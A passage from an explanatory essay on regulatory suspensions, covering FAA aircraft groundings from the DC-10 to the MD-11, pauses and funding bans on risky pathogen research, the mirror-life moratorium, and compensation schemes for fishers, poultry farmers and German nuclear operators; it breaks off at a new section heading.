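The DC-10 grounding of 1979 began with an accident much like the one in Louisville. On 25 May the left engine and pylon tore off an American Airlines DC-10 during takeoff from Chicago, and 273 people died. On 28 May the FAA ordered inspections, as the NTSB had recommended, and the next day it briefly grounded the U.S. DC-10 fleet for more thorough ones. By 2 June the NTSB had linked the cracks in the engine mounts to a maintenance shortcut in which some airlines used forklifts to remove the engine and pylon in one piece.

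The FAA then grounded only the jets on which mechanics had used the shortcut. An airline passengers' association sued for a full grounding. One judge deferred to the FAA, and another ordered the grounding. Late on 5 June, the FAA confirmed that the first inspections had missed cracks in two more American Airlines jets, and at 2:20 the next morning it suspended the type certificate. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, called the decision "extreme and unwarranted".

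The table compares this case with the later ones.

| Aircraft | What happened | Full US grounding | Physical evidence at the time | Return to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 | Engine tore off, 25 May 1979, 273 deaths | 12 days later | Cracked engine mounts | July 1979 |
| 787 | Battery fires, January 2013, no deaths | 9 days after the first fire | Burnt batteries | April 2013 |
| 737 MAX | Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019, 346 deaths | 135 days after the first crash, 3 days after the second | A flap part and similar flight paths | From November 2020 |
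| 737 MAX 9 | Panel blew out, 5 January 2024, no deaths | 1 day later | A hole in the fuselage | January 2024 |
| MD-11 | Engine tore off, 4 November 2025, 15 deaths | 4 days later | A detached engine and pylon | From May 2026 |

The two groundings since 2019 were quick, but the FAA had also acted quickly before then. It grounded the 787 within hours of the second battery incident, although nobody had died. And in one of the two recent cases, the MD-11, it took a day longer to act than it had with the MAX after the Ethiopian crash.

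The later cases were also easier. A missing panel or engine could be seen without satellite data, whereas the MAX's fault was in its software. The MD-11 was developed from the DC-10, so the FAA had seen a similar failure before. Boeing had already recommended pausing MD-11 flights, and UPS and FedEx had stopped them the night before the order, according to FreightWaves' *FAA grounds all MD-11 freighter aircraft for inspection*.

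Fleet size only partly explains the FAA's willingness to ground aircraft. The MD-11 was old and few airlines still flew it, but the MAX 9 order covered 171 fairly new jets, more than twice the number of MAXs U.S. airlines had in 2019. Mechanics could inspect a MAX 9 panel quickly, which made the decision to ground it easier. The FAA (2024) approved an inspection and maintenance procedure 19 days after the accident. On the same day it refused to let Boeing expand MAX production, which probably mattered more to the company than the short grounding.

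Since 2019 the FAA has not had to ground a large, new fleet over a hidden fault while the manufacturer insisted the aircraft was safe. The closest earlier case was the DC-10 suspension, 40 years before the MAX. The inspector general's first recommendation in 2023 was that the FAA document how it makes key safety decisions, such as grounding a fleet. The agency agreed, and a written process might help in a harder case.

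### Suspending first and investigating afterwards

A temporary grounding lets officials act before they know what went wrong. In *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues*, Broderick said the MD-11 order gave investigators time while removing the risk of another such accident.

Grounding a fleet needs less evidence than banning it permanently, because the regulator only has to decide about the next few days and can reverse a mistaken grounding at little cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a fleet has a fault, that a faulty fleet would crash once every 100 days on average, and that a crash does $2 billion of harm. The expected harm from flying is then $2 million a day. If a grounding costs $1 million a day, the regulator should order one. If inspections then cut the chance of a fault to 2%, the expected harm falls to $400,000 a day and the aircraft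 should fly again.

Officials may find it hard to lift a grounding. Before an accident, people will blame them for stopping aircraft that seem safe, but after one, they will be blamed far more for another crash than for one more month of lost revenue. In the blame model, a becomes much larger than b. In April 2026, McGarvey (2026), who represents Louisville in Congress, urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently, but the next month the agency approved Boeing's procedure for returning the jets to service. Kulisch, in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*, reported that FedEx and Boeing had jointly developed a new part to correct the flaw.

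The owner also loses money for as long as the investigation keeps the aircraft grounded, including any time the regulator wastes. A binding end date would limit those losses, but it could put a dangerous aircraft back in the air. A compromise would be to make the FAA publish, every month or so, what it still needs to know before it will lift the order.

### Several authorities that can act alone

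Each country decides whether aircraft on its own register may fly, so a manufacturer cannot keep a type in service worldwide by persuading one regulator. Foreign regulators had not been the first to certify the MAX and had no domestic manufacturer of it to protect. Their groundings also meant that if a MAX had crashed in the United States on 12 March 2019, the FAA would have had to explain why it had let the type keep flying when so many other regulators had grounded it.

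Acting alone also means acting on less information. *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* reports that FAA officials were frustrated that other authorities grounded the MAX before they had data linking the crashes. Their frustration had some basis, because if forty regulators follow the first few only to avoid being last, their decisions add little evidence that the aircraft is unsafe. The early authorities turned out to be right about the MAX, but the same rush could ground a safe aircraft.

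The DC-10 case shows that authorities can also disagree about when to end a grounding. After the American suspension, many European governments grounded their DC-10s too. They agreed on a special inspection programme and let the jets fly again from 19 June. By the end of the month, foreign airlines were flying their DC-10s everywhere except to the United States, which kept them out until 13 July. The European airlines' losses in those last weeks look wrongful, though a few weeks without an accident are weak evidence that the jets were safe.

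The airlines sued, and in 1981 they won. The appeals court based its decision, *British Caledonian Airways Limited, Petitioner, v. Langhorne Bond* (Robb, 1981), on the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Article 33 requires a country to accept another country's airworthiness certificates if the issuing country's requirements meet the minimum international standards. The FAA had never claimed that the Europeans fell short of those standards. It argued that another article let it close American airspace in an emergency, but the court held that that article covered dangers on the ground affecting all aircraft, not doubts about one model.

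The ruling protects airlines from governments that might use safety as an excuse to shut out foreign competitors. But under the court's reading, European governments had no clear right in March 2019 to turn away MAXs registered in the United States while the FAA still considered them airworthy. The ruling binds only American officials, and even they included foreign MAXs in the 2019 order. Few governments had reason to object by then, because most had already grounded the jets themselves.

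A government can also ground its own airlines' aircraft for trade or political reasons, and Article 33 does not prevent this. In 2019 China was in a tariff dispute with the United States and was developing a competitor to the 737, so grounding an American jet carried little political risk for its leaders. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA lifted its order. This does not prove a political motive, because the pandemic had sharply reduced air travel in China and the original decision was sound.

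The home country's regulator may have the opposite bias. Boeing is one of America's largest exporters, and a long grounding by the FAA damages its sales everywhere. Letting other countries act alone makes wrongful groundings more likely, but it also means passengers elsewhere do not have to depend on a regulator whose country would lose the most from a grounding.

### An investigator that approves nothing

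The NTSB can recommend changes after an accident, but it does not certify aircraft or write the rules for them, so it can criticise an approval without admitting its own mistake. David Graham's managers at the FDA could not do that over Vioxx. The NTSB's recommendations also put pressure on the FAA, because officials who ignore one will find it hard to defend themselves if another aircraft crashes.

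The NTSB can move quickly when the evidence is physical. It recommended the first DC-10 inspections within three days of the Chicago crash. In November 2025, 16 days after the Louisville crash, it published a preliminary report on the fatigue cracks in the MD-11's engine mount. But the FAA had grounded the aircraft 12 days earlier. A regulator that always waited for the investigator's findings would leave aircraft flying during the most uncertain period.

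The investigator also depends on foreign authorities and the manufacturer. Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations of the two MAX crashes, and the NTSB only assisted them. On the call that persuaded Bahrami to ground the MAX, Boeing's staff presented the evidence, and the company's accident investigator joined from Ethiopia. Investigations rely on manufacturers' engineers because they are often the only people who can interpret a damaged part quickly. As a result, the company under suspicion may see the evidence before the regulator does.

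The biggest drawback of keeping the NTSB separate is that it cannot order anyone to act. In November 2014 it completed its investigation of a 787 battery fire, more than a year after the FAA had let the 787 fly again. The investigation found inadequate testing, flawed technical assumptions and weak FAA oversight of Boeing. The House committee found very similar problems in the certification of the 737 MAX, which the FAA completed in March 2017.

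## Limiting research that could help make biological weapons

Officials who stop a dangerous experiment often have no evidence of harm, because the microbe they fear may not exist yet. By contrast, investigators can examine the wreckage after a plane crash, and doctors can count the patients harmed by a withdrawn drug. If officials wait and the microbe escapes, they can't recall it like a product, and nobody can recall a method once a journal has published it. The knowledge, careers and possible vaccines lost by stopping research are also hard to see.

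A clean record is weak evidence of safety here, as it was for offshore drilling. If 20 laboratories each had a 1-in-10,000 chance every year of starting a pandemic that killed 10 million people, each would cause 1,000 deaths a year on average. Yet the chance that none of them started a pandemic in 50 years would be about 90%.

Research may already have caused a global outbreak. In 1977 a flu strain that had vanished in the 1950s came back and spread around the world. Its genes had hardly changed in the meantime, so many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

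### Nixon and the 1972 convention

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American military research to defence, such as vaccines. The armed forces destroyed their stocks, and part of Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the weapons programme, became a cancer research laboratory. The government owned the whole programme, so no company could sue. Many of the scientists could move to related work. Nixon could also still rely on nuclear weapons, and his advisers doubted that biological ones were much use in war.

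The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, extended the ban to other countries. It forbids them to make or keep microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A government may therefore grow a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine, so an inspector would have to judge why the government was growing it as well as what was in the laboratory.

The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's role only in 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheats and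 might expose drug companies' trade secrets. Concern for industry value is therefore one reason the convention still has no inspections.

### Scientists who stop themselves

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different species. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and not to do the most dangerous ones.

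The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove unnecessary requirements for low-risk work.

Some of the delay was an unjustified loss, but it lasted only about seven months. Critics complain that the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda and that most participants wanted to resume their research. The scientists did have a stake in the outcome, but their estimate of the danger has held up well.

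Flu researchers tried a similar pause in 2012. The year before, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had revealed that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers wanted to know whether the wild virus could start a human pandemic. Critics feared that the work would lead to an accident or that someone would copy it to make a weapon. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out details, then accepted revised versions of both papers. The Dutch government made its team apply for an export licence before publishing.

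In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The US government published new rules for such experiments the month after the pause ended, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

Unlike an American funding rule, the pause applied across borders and regardless of who funded the research. This was possible because few laboratories could do the work and most of the leading ones had joined. A scientist who stops alone may see a rival publish first, just as a country that cuts its mackerel quota alone may see others catch the fish. A joint pause removes that risk only while everyone keeps to it, and any signatory could have left. The signatories also decided which experiments the pause covered and when to resume them, and they gave up nothing permanently.

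### A funder that polices its own grants

A funder has advantages that most regulators lack. The FDA has to produce new evidence before it can reopen an approval, whereas NIH can turn down a proposal without proving that it is dangerous. Grants also end after a few years, so scientists have to justify their work again. But NIH exists to advance medical research, which gives it much the same conflict as a regulator that is also required to promote its industry.

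These experiments are usually called gain-of-function research, because they give a microbe a new or stronger trait. Much of this work is harmless. In October 2014, after the accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped paying for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. NIH's director said the funding pause halted 21 projects, ten of which the agency later exempted, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Infowarrior's *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*. The other 11, eight on flu and three on MERS, stayed on hold, according to Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses*.

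The pause ended in December 2017, on the day the health department published a new review system (CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). If NIH wanted to fund a project that might produce an enhanced pandemic microbe, it now had to refer the proposal to a panel in the department.

By July 2025 NIH had referred four projects. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that researchers changed or dropped parts of three to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the fourth. The panel approved two of the four in 2018, after the earlier pause had interrupted them, and both finished in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The panel also approved a third with extra precautions, but the researchers switched to methods that didn't involve enhanced microbes.

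The panel saw only four projects, while NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects each year on the most tightly controlled microbes and toxins. Most of those would not have made anything more dangerous, so the comparison does not give a refusal rate. Applicants could also avoid the panel by removing the risky part of a proposal. If NIH had warned 20 applicants and 16 had done so, the panel would have seen only four projects even though the system had changed 16 others. The Congressional Research Service found no public data on how many researchers withdrew. GAO recommended that the department publish more about its reviews, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

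Critics have better evidence than the low count. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that NIH kept funding experiments on SARS-like viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China during the 2014 pause, and that the panel never reviewed them after 2017. Government emails in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, indicate that an NIH committee vetted the project informally.

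NIH said the experiments fell outside its definition because nobody expected them to make the viruses more dangerous to people. It may have read the definition correctly, but it was deciding whether a stricter rule applied to its own grant. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. This lapse therefore does not settle how the pandemic began.

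In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that would have sent more studies to special review. It satisfied people on both sides of the debate. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, gave it an A minus, though he complained that the public would learn too little about the reviews (Zimmer and Mueller (2024)). Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who has defended virus research, was also largely positive. But funders would still have decided which proposals needed the toughest review. Nobody found out how well the policy worked, because President Trump ordered its replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

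### Forty suspended projects

Trump's order told officials to write a new policy within 120 days and to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH ended support for such work in countries of concern or countries with weak oversight, and suspended the rest. In *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House promised that the order would not impede productive research and accused scientists of using subjective interpretations of earlier policies to avoid oversight.

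In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects, and people on both sides of the debate over restricting risky research thought it had picked the wrong ones. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 suspended awards for work on the disease. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Much of the suspended work was meant to find targets for new drugs and vaccines.

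Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and a leading critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that the list left out dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu. He accused NIH's virology staff of nullifying the order by not reporting the projects they managed. If he is right, junior officials chose not to enforce the order, against their leaders' wishes. Offices may instead have read a vague definition differently. NIH's deputy director had also flagged 172 more awards for possible suspension, so the list of 40 was not final.

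The new policy was due by early September 2025, but the White House did not issue it until 20 July 2026. Other research pauses have also gone on for a long time:

| Pause | Who decided | Intended length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some experiments joining DNA, 1974 | Biologists | Until an international meeting | About 7 months |
| Bird flu transmission, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | 60 days | About 12 months |
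| Enhanced flu, SARS and MERS viruses, 2014 | US government | Until it had new rules | 38 months |
| "Dangerous gain-of-function research", 2025 | US government | Until a new policy, due in 120 days | More than 18 months by mid-November 2026 |

An airline can put a grounded jet back into service after 18 months, but a research team paused for that long may have lost its cell cultures, its laboratory animals and a young scientist on a two-year contract. Officials face few consequences for letting a pause run on, because nobody can identify a vaccine that was never developed because of it.

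### What the pauses cost

Virologists argue that these pauses leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak. In a letter to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the 2025 suspensions were hampering work on treatments and diagnostic tests (ASM, 2025). Some of the halted projects studied the antibodies that people produce against deadly viruses and did not use a dangerous microbe, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 虎嗅网's Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*.

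The evidence about surveillance (tracking viruses in people and animals) is thinner. The 2014 pause did not cover tests on naturally occurring viruses unless scientists expected those tests to make them more dangerous. It could have slowed surveillance indirectly, because laboratories use experiments to learn which mutations to look for. The pause also put on hold attempts to make better seasonal flu vaccines, according to Science Trends. NIH exempted nearly half of the 21 projects, so it evidently came to think the pause was too broad.

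How much a lost project matters depends on whether this research leads to useful medicines. Seven of the eight experts GAO asked agreed that riskier gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One expert who saw a benefit cited its use in testing COVID-19 vaccines. Another who disagreed said that companies develop medicines against threats found in nature, where a dangerous strain made in a laboratory may never appear.

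GAO found no outbreak that had definitively resulted from such research, although one expert was convinced that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Both the benefit and the harm therefore have to be largely inferred. The tuberculosis suspensions are easier to judge because the risk of a pandemic was very low and the disease kills more than a million people a year. Most of those suspensions were probably wrongful losses.

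### The ban of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that meet two conditions. The work must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily or resist treatment, or bringing back an extinct one. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society. Research that only might meet the definition can still get money after a review:

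1. The researcher states in writing whether the proposal could qualify.
2. If it could, a committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps to assess the risks and benefits.
3. The funding agency checks the statement and sends doubtful proposals to a new independent body.
4. That body makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.
5. The agency decides.

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that funders would no longer mark their own homework, 虎嗅网 reported. This is only partly true, because the funding agency still makes the final decision and usually chooses what the independent body sees. The body can check up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their projects are harmless. If 2,000 researchers filed such statements and 20 were wrong, it would find about five at most. Still, an agency that overrules published advice from outsiders will have to explain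 its decision more fully than NIH did over Wuhan.

The ban depends heavily on judgement, even though it looks like a binding limit. Officials have to decide what counts as a "substantial risk" and as serious harm, whereas a fishery council can compare its quota with a number. Under a footnote, they must also weigh possible medical benefits. Earlier policies relied more on lists of named microbes, which are easier to apply but can't include a microbe that nobody has made. Lipsitch thought the new policy's effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

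Gronvall, who had welcomed the 2024 policy, thought this one was meant to frighten scientists away from all research on infectious disease. She pointed out that researchers do experiments because they often can't predict the results. If a result unexpectedly meets the definition, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report it can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

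A penalty like that can deter safe work. Suppose a laboratory gets $1 million a year from the government and sees a 2% chance that officials will find a violation in one experiment. Five years without grants would cost it $5 million, so the expected loss is $100,000. The laboratory will probably drop the experiment if the work is worth less than that. A weaker penalty would deter fewer honest scientists but would also give careless ones less reason to report.

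The paused projects were still on hold in mid-November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said they would stay paused until the agency issued its own requirements, which the policy called for by 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still had the policy under future changes on 16 November. The independent body was due in October. *Research Reviews*, from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office, said that a federally funded research centre would run the body and that details would follow.

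### Private and foreign laboratories

A funder can refuse to pay for dangerous research, but it can't stop others from paying for it. In 2017 a Canadian team revealed that it had rebuilt an extinct relative of the smallpox virus in the hope of making a safer vaccine. An American drug company had funded the work, so US rules on federal grants did not apply.

The 2026 policy closes part of this gap. A university that takes federal money for the life sciences must now examine all its research in the field, whoever pays for it, and report any risky private projects to its main funding agency once a year. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar. The White House acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop private work altogether. The ban does not cover research done only on computers, unless it involves a foreign organisation on a government list,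 though officials plan to monitor the use of AI in biology (Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)).

Controls on suppliers could reach private laboratories more easily, because many experiments begin with an order for custom-made DNA. From July 2027, scientists with federal grants will have to buy it from suppliers that follow the government's screening rules. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* points out that only Congress can extend the requirement to everyone else.

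The United States has banned federal funding for life sciences research in China and other countries of concern. The ban ensures that American taxpayers will not pay for another project like the one in Wuhan. But those countries can still pay for the same experiments, and the United States loses the access and influence that came with its grants. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said the policy was a step towards holding other countries to American standards. Within the United States, he would rather spend money on safer laboratories and better training than risk banning useful research.

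### Agreeing not to start

Scientists and governments can also agree to give up a line of research before anyone depends on it. The main test of this so far is mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but all known life builds its proteins and DNA from the same forms. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite ones.

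In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. They feared that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium, that the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria could not attack it, and that it might spread through people, animals and plants. They asked funders not to support its creation unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that goal.

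Agreement came more easily than it had over viruses, partly because there was little to lose. The 38 thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. No company sold one, and few scientists had built careers on the idea. The most promising medical use was in single mirror molecules, which might make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Making them does not require a living mirror organism, and the warning left scientists free to study them.

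In the blame model's terms, L was tiny and H was enormous. If a ban cost $20 million and the possible harm were $10 trillion, the ban would be worthwhile even if the chance of disaster were only 2 in a million. But the same calculation would justify banning almost anything if someone could imagine a big enough disaster, so supporters still need good reasons to think the danger is real. L could also be larger than it looks, since nobody knows what scientists might have learned later from the banned research.

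In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee took up the warning and called for a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. A footnote in the 2026 US policy bars federal funding for it. 虎嗅网 reported that no government had yet passed a law against it, and that some scientists think a ban would be premature. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that a mirror organism is still a distant prospect and has defended research on mirror-image molecules.

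Dissenters can fairly object that the case for a ban rests on inference, because nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one. But scientists can safely test some of the reasoning, for example by checking how well immune cells recognise mirror molecules. If those cells responded strongly, the case would be weaker.

The harder disagreement is about where research should stop. A cheap way of making large mirror proteins would help drug companies, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. If a rule forbids only the finished organism, scientists can complete nearly every step towards it. By then, some companies may depend on those steps and would lose much more by giving them up than they would now. Stopping work earlier would sacrifice more possible drugs to prevent something that might never have happened.

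The agreement covers private and foreign scientists only if they choose to follow it, and no one has the power to inspect their laboratories. It has an advantage over the bird flu pause, because building a mirror bacterium would probably take a large team many years, during which other scientists might notice. That protection will weaken as the work gets cheaper. The US government has to review its policy at least every four years, so it should reconsider the footnote about twice before the earliest date when the 38 scientists thought anyone could make a mirror bacterium.

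## Compensating those who lose and bundling the losses

Scientists could agree not to make mirror bacteria because hardly anyone's income depended on them. When a safety decision threatens a fishing harbour or a poultry farm, a government can try to make the loss easier to accept by paying the losers, giving them a claim on whatever the decision protects, or combining many losses into one decision.

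### How payment changes the decision

In the invented example behind the blame model, the official delayed a worthwhile ban because blame made it look as if the ban would prevent only $100 million of harm while costing the makers $200 million. If the government pays the makers $120 million, their loss falls to $80 million and the official has reason to impose the ban. The country still loses $200 million, but taxpayers bear most of it. With 100 million taxpayers, each loses $1.20, which few people will protest.

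Compensation may also lead people to report danger sooner. A farmer who finds a few dead hens knows that reporting them will bring a team to kill the rest. If the government pays for the birds it kills but not for those that die of the virus first, the farmer loses more money the longer they wait to report.

But if compensation is paid from the regulator's own budget, it gives officials a new reason to wait, much as the thrift insurers waited when their fund was too small to close insolvent thrifts. Compensation can also make people less careful and keep them in an industry that is too big.

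### Canada's aid to cod workers

Canada began paying fishers and plant workers when it closed the northern cod fishery in 1992. As other stocks collapsed, the government replaced the first programmes in 1994 with The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS). It cost C$1.9 billion and supported more than 40,000 people.

TAGS was also meant to shrink the industry. Even before the collapse, the fleet could catch at least twice the available fish. Auditor General Denis Desautels testified that the government wanted to remove half of all groundfish licences, but that its measures would remove only about 23% (House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans, *Evidence*, 1997). By then Canada had spent more than C$3 billion on aid and restructuring.

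Part of this money went on buybacks, in which a government pays fishers to give up their boats or licences for good. The Auditor General of Canada's *Fisheries and Oceans Canada*, a 1997 audit of the department, gives the results:

| Scheme | Licences retired | Cost | Average cost per licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First buyback, from 1992 | 876 | C$24.8 million | about C$28,000 |
| TAGS buyback, 1995–96 | 478 | C$59.7 million | about C$125,000 |

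The second buyback was expensive partly because fishers who sold their licences also gave up future TAGS payments, and making up for those took about 38% of the money. Only 333 fishers accepted early retirement, since they could get similar support from TAGS and keep their licences. When more people qualified for income support than the government had expected, it moved money from the buyback to pay them.

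A buyback can also retire boats without reducing the catch. If a government buys a fifth of the boats and the remaining owners fit gear that makes each boat 25% more effective, the fleet can catch as much as before. The TAGS auction accepted the bids that asked for the least money per tonne of past landings, which was a sensible way to favour active boats. But the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that controls spending, capped the bids and required three-quarters of the sellers to have small boats. The auditors thought these rules made the boats with the biggest catches less likely to leave.

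Desautels stressed that he was not criticising income support itself. A family in a harbour with no other employer needed money whether or not the fleet shrank, and some witnesses told a Canadian House of Commons committee that TAGS was compensation for the government's mismanagement of the cod, not welfare. The government also pointed out that some 14,800 people on TAGS had found work outside the groundfish industry, according to openparliament.ca, though some of them would probably have left without TAGS.

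Haste caused some of the waste. Desautels (1999) reported on about C$150 million of TAGS grants and found that officials had signed more than half of the agreements after the projects had started. He judged the successor programme to be better planned. A government that designs its aid before a crisis has time to check who will qualify, and can offer the aid while a smaller cut might still help. Canada's aid came too late to make it easier to halve the quota in 1989, but it probably made the closure easier to maintain.

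### Paying for culled poultry

When bird flu reaches an American farm, the government orders the owner to destroy the flock and pays its market value through the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. APHIS says clear, predictable payments encourage early reporting. That is plausible, but the effect may be greater for slower diseases, because bird flu kills chickens so fast that a farmer could not hide an outbreak for long.

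Payment can also weaken a farmer's reasons to keep the virus out. Suppose a flock is worth $3 million and has a 10% chance of infection each year. Precautions costing $100,000 would halve that chance. The farmer's average yearly cost depends on the rule for compensation:

| Rule | Without precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | $300,000 | $250,000 |
| Government always pays 80% | $60,000 | $130,000 |
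| Government pays 80% only if the farmer took precautions | $300,000 | $130,000 |

Compensating farmers whether or not they took precautions makes it cheaper for them to be careless. If only those who took precautions are compensated, farmers gain even more from taking them than they would with no compensation at all.

APHIS's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024) describes how the United States has moved in stages towards making compensation conditional on a farm's plan for keeping disease out. In the outbreak of 2014–15, the agency at first paid in full whether or not a farm had such a plan. From 2016 larger farms had to state that they had a plan and were following it, and from 2018 state officials audited the paperwork every two years. Bird flu returned in 2022, and by November 2024 APHIS had paid out $1.25 billion. Sixty-seven commercial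 farms had been infected at least twice, including 19 that had been infected three times or more.

APHIS put the payments for birds on the small number of repeatedly infected farms at $227 million, about 18% of the total. The cost of responding to the outbreaks on those farms brought the figure to about $296 million.

Since 31 December 2024, an infected farm has had to pass an inspection before restocking if the owner wants compensation for the new birds, and another every six months until the state is free of the disease. Farms just outside an infected zone must also pass an inspection before bringing in birds. Inspectors now look at the farm itself, in person or by video, instead of only reading the plan.

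APHIS found that none of the previously infected farms that had volunteered for such an audit were infected again within 180 days of restocking. This is encouraging, but farmers who volunteer are probably more careful than most. A second infection also doesn't prove carelessness, because wild birds were the main source of the virus and even a well-run farm beside a wetland may be infected twice.

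The condition also weakens the argument about reporting, because a farmer who has failed the audit gets nothing for calling the authorities. APHIS can reduce this problem by helping farms to pass, and it offers voluntary assessments to farms outside the affected areas, according to its *USDA Announces Biosecurity Assessments and Audits to Support Avian Influenza Prevention*. The audit covers practices such as boot-washing and cleaning up spilled feed, and does not limit the size of the industry. Farm Forward, which campaigns against factory farming, wants payments to also encourage deeper changes, such as keeping fewer animals in the same space.

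### Germany's settlement with its nuclear companies

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government decided to close all the country's nuclear plants by the end of 2022. Ten years later it agreed to pay the owners about €2.4 billion, of which the Swedish company Vattenfall got €1.425 billion, according to Clean Energy Wire. RWE (2021) reported that it would receive about €860 million for the 25.9 million megawatt-hours it had lost the right to generate, at €33.22 each, and around €20 million for wasted investments.

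The owners based their case on earlier promises. A 2002 phase-out plan had allowed them to generate fixed amounts of electricity before their plants closed. In 2010 the government extended the plants' lives, but it reversed the extension the next year. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* reports that a 2016 court ruling forced the government to pass a law offering up to €1 billion, and that the court rejected this law as inadequate in 2020. Nuclear Engineering International reported that, in return for the final settlement, the companies dropped all their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's claim before an international tribunal.

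The money cannot have made the government more willing to act in 2011, because nobody had agreed to pay it. It is more likely to affect later governments, which now know that a sudden reversal may be expensive. That may protect industries from wrongful losses, since ministers who have to pay for a closure will check more carefully whether it is necessary. But it could equally discourage a closure that safety requires.

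### Why drug and aircraft makers bear their own losses

Merck got no public compensation for Vioxx, and UPS and FedEx bore the costs of the MD-11 grounding. One justification for making a manufacturer bear the loss is that it designs, tests and profits from the product. If taxpayers paid for every failed drug, companies would have less reason to look for side effects before launch. A permit to sell a drug also lasts only as long as the evidence supports it, so withdrawing it doesn't break a promise like the one Germany made.

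A large company can also absorb the loss more easily than an individual can. Merck had other drugs, and most of its shareholders owned other shares, whereas a cod fisher might have put all their money into one boat.

Neither point fully explains the difference. FedEx did not design the MD-11, and some of its grounded aircraft may have been sound, so its position was closer to that of a farmer whose healthy hens are culled. An airline can try to recover its losses from the manufacturer, but a farmer has no equivalent party to sue. Politics probably matters too, because farms and fishing harbours are concentrated in particular constituencies, where their owners vote.

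The argument about reporting also applies to drug and aircraft companies, since they often know of a danger before the regulator does. Governments mostly rely on penalties and lawsuits to make them disclose it. A penalty works if the evidence is likely to come out anyway and the company can afford to pay, as Merck could after Vioxx. It works much less well against a start-up with one product, which may go bankrupt whether or not it discloses the danger.

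### Tradable shares of the catch

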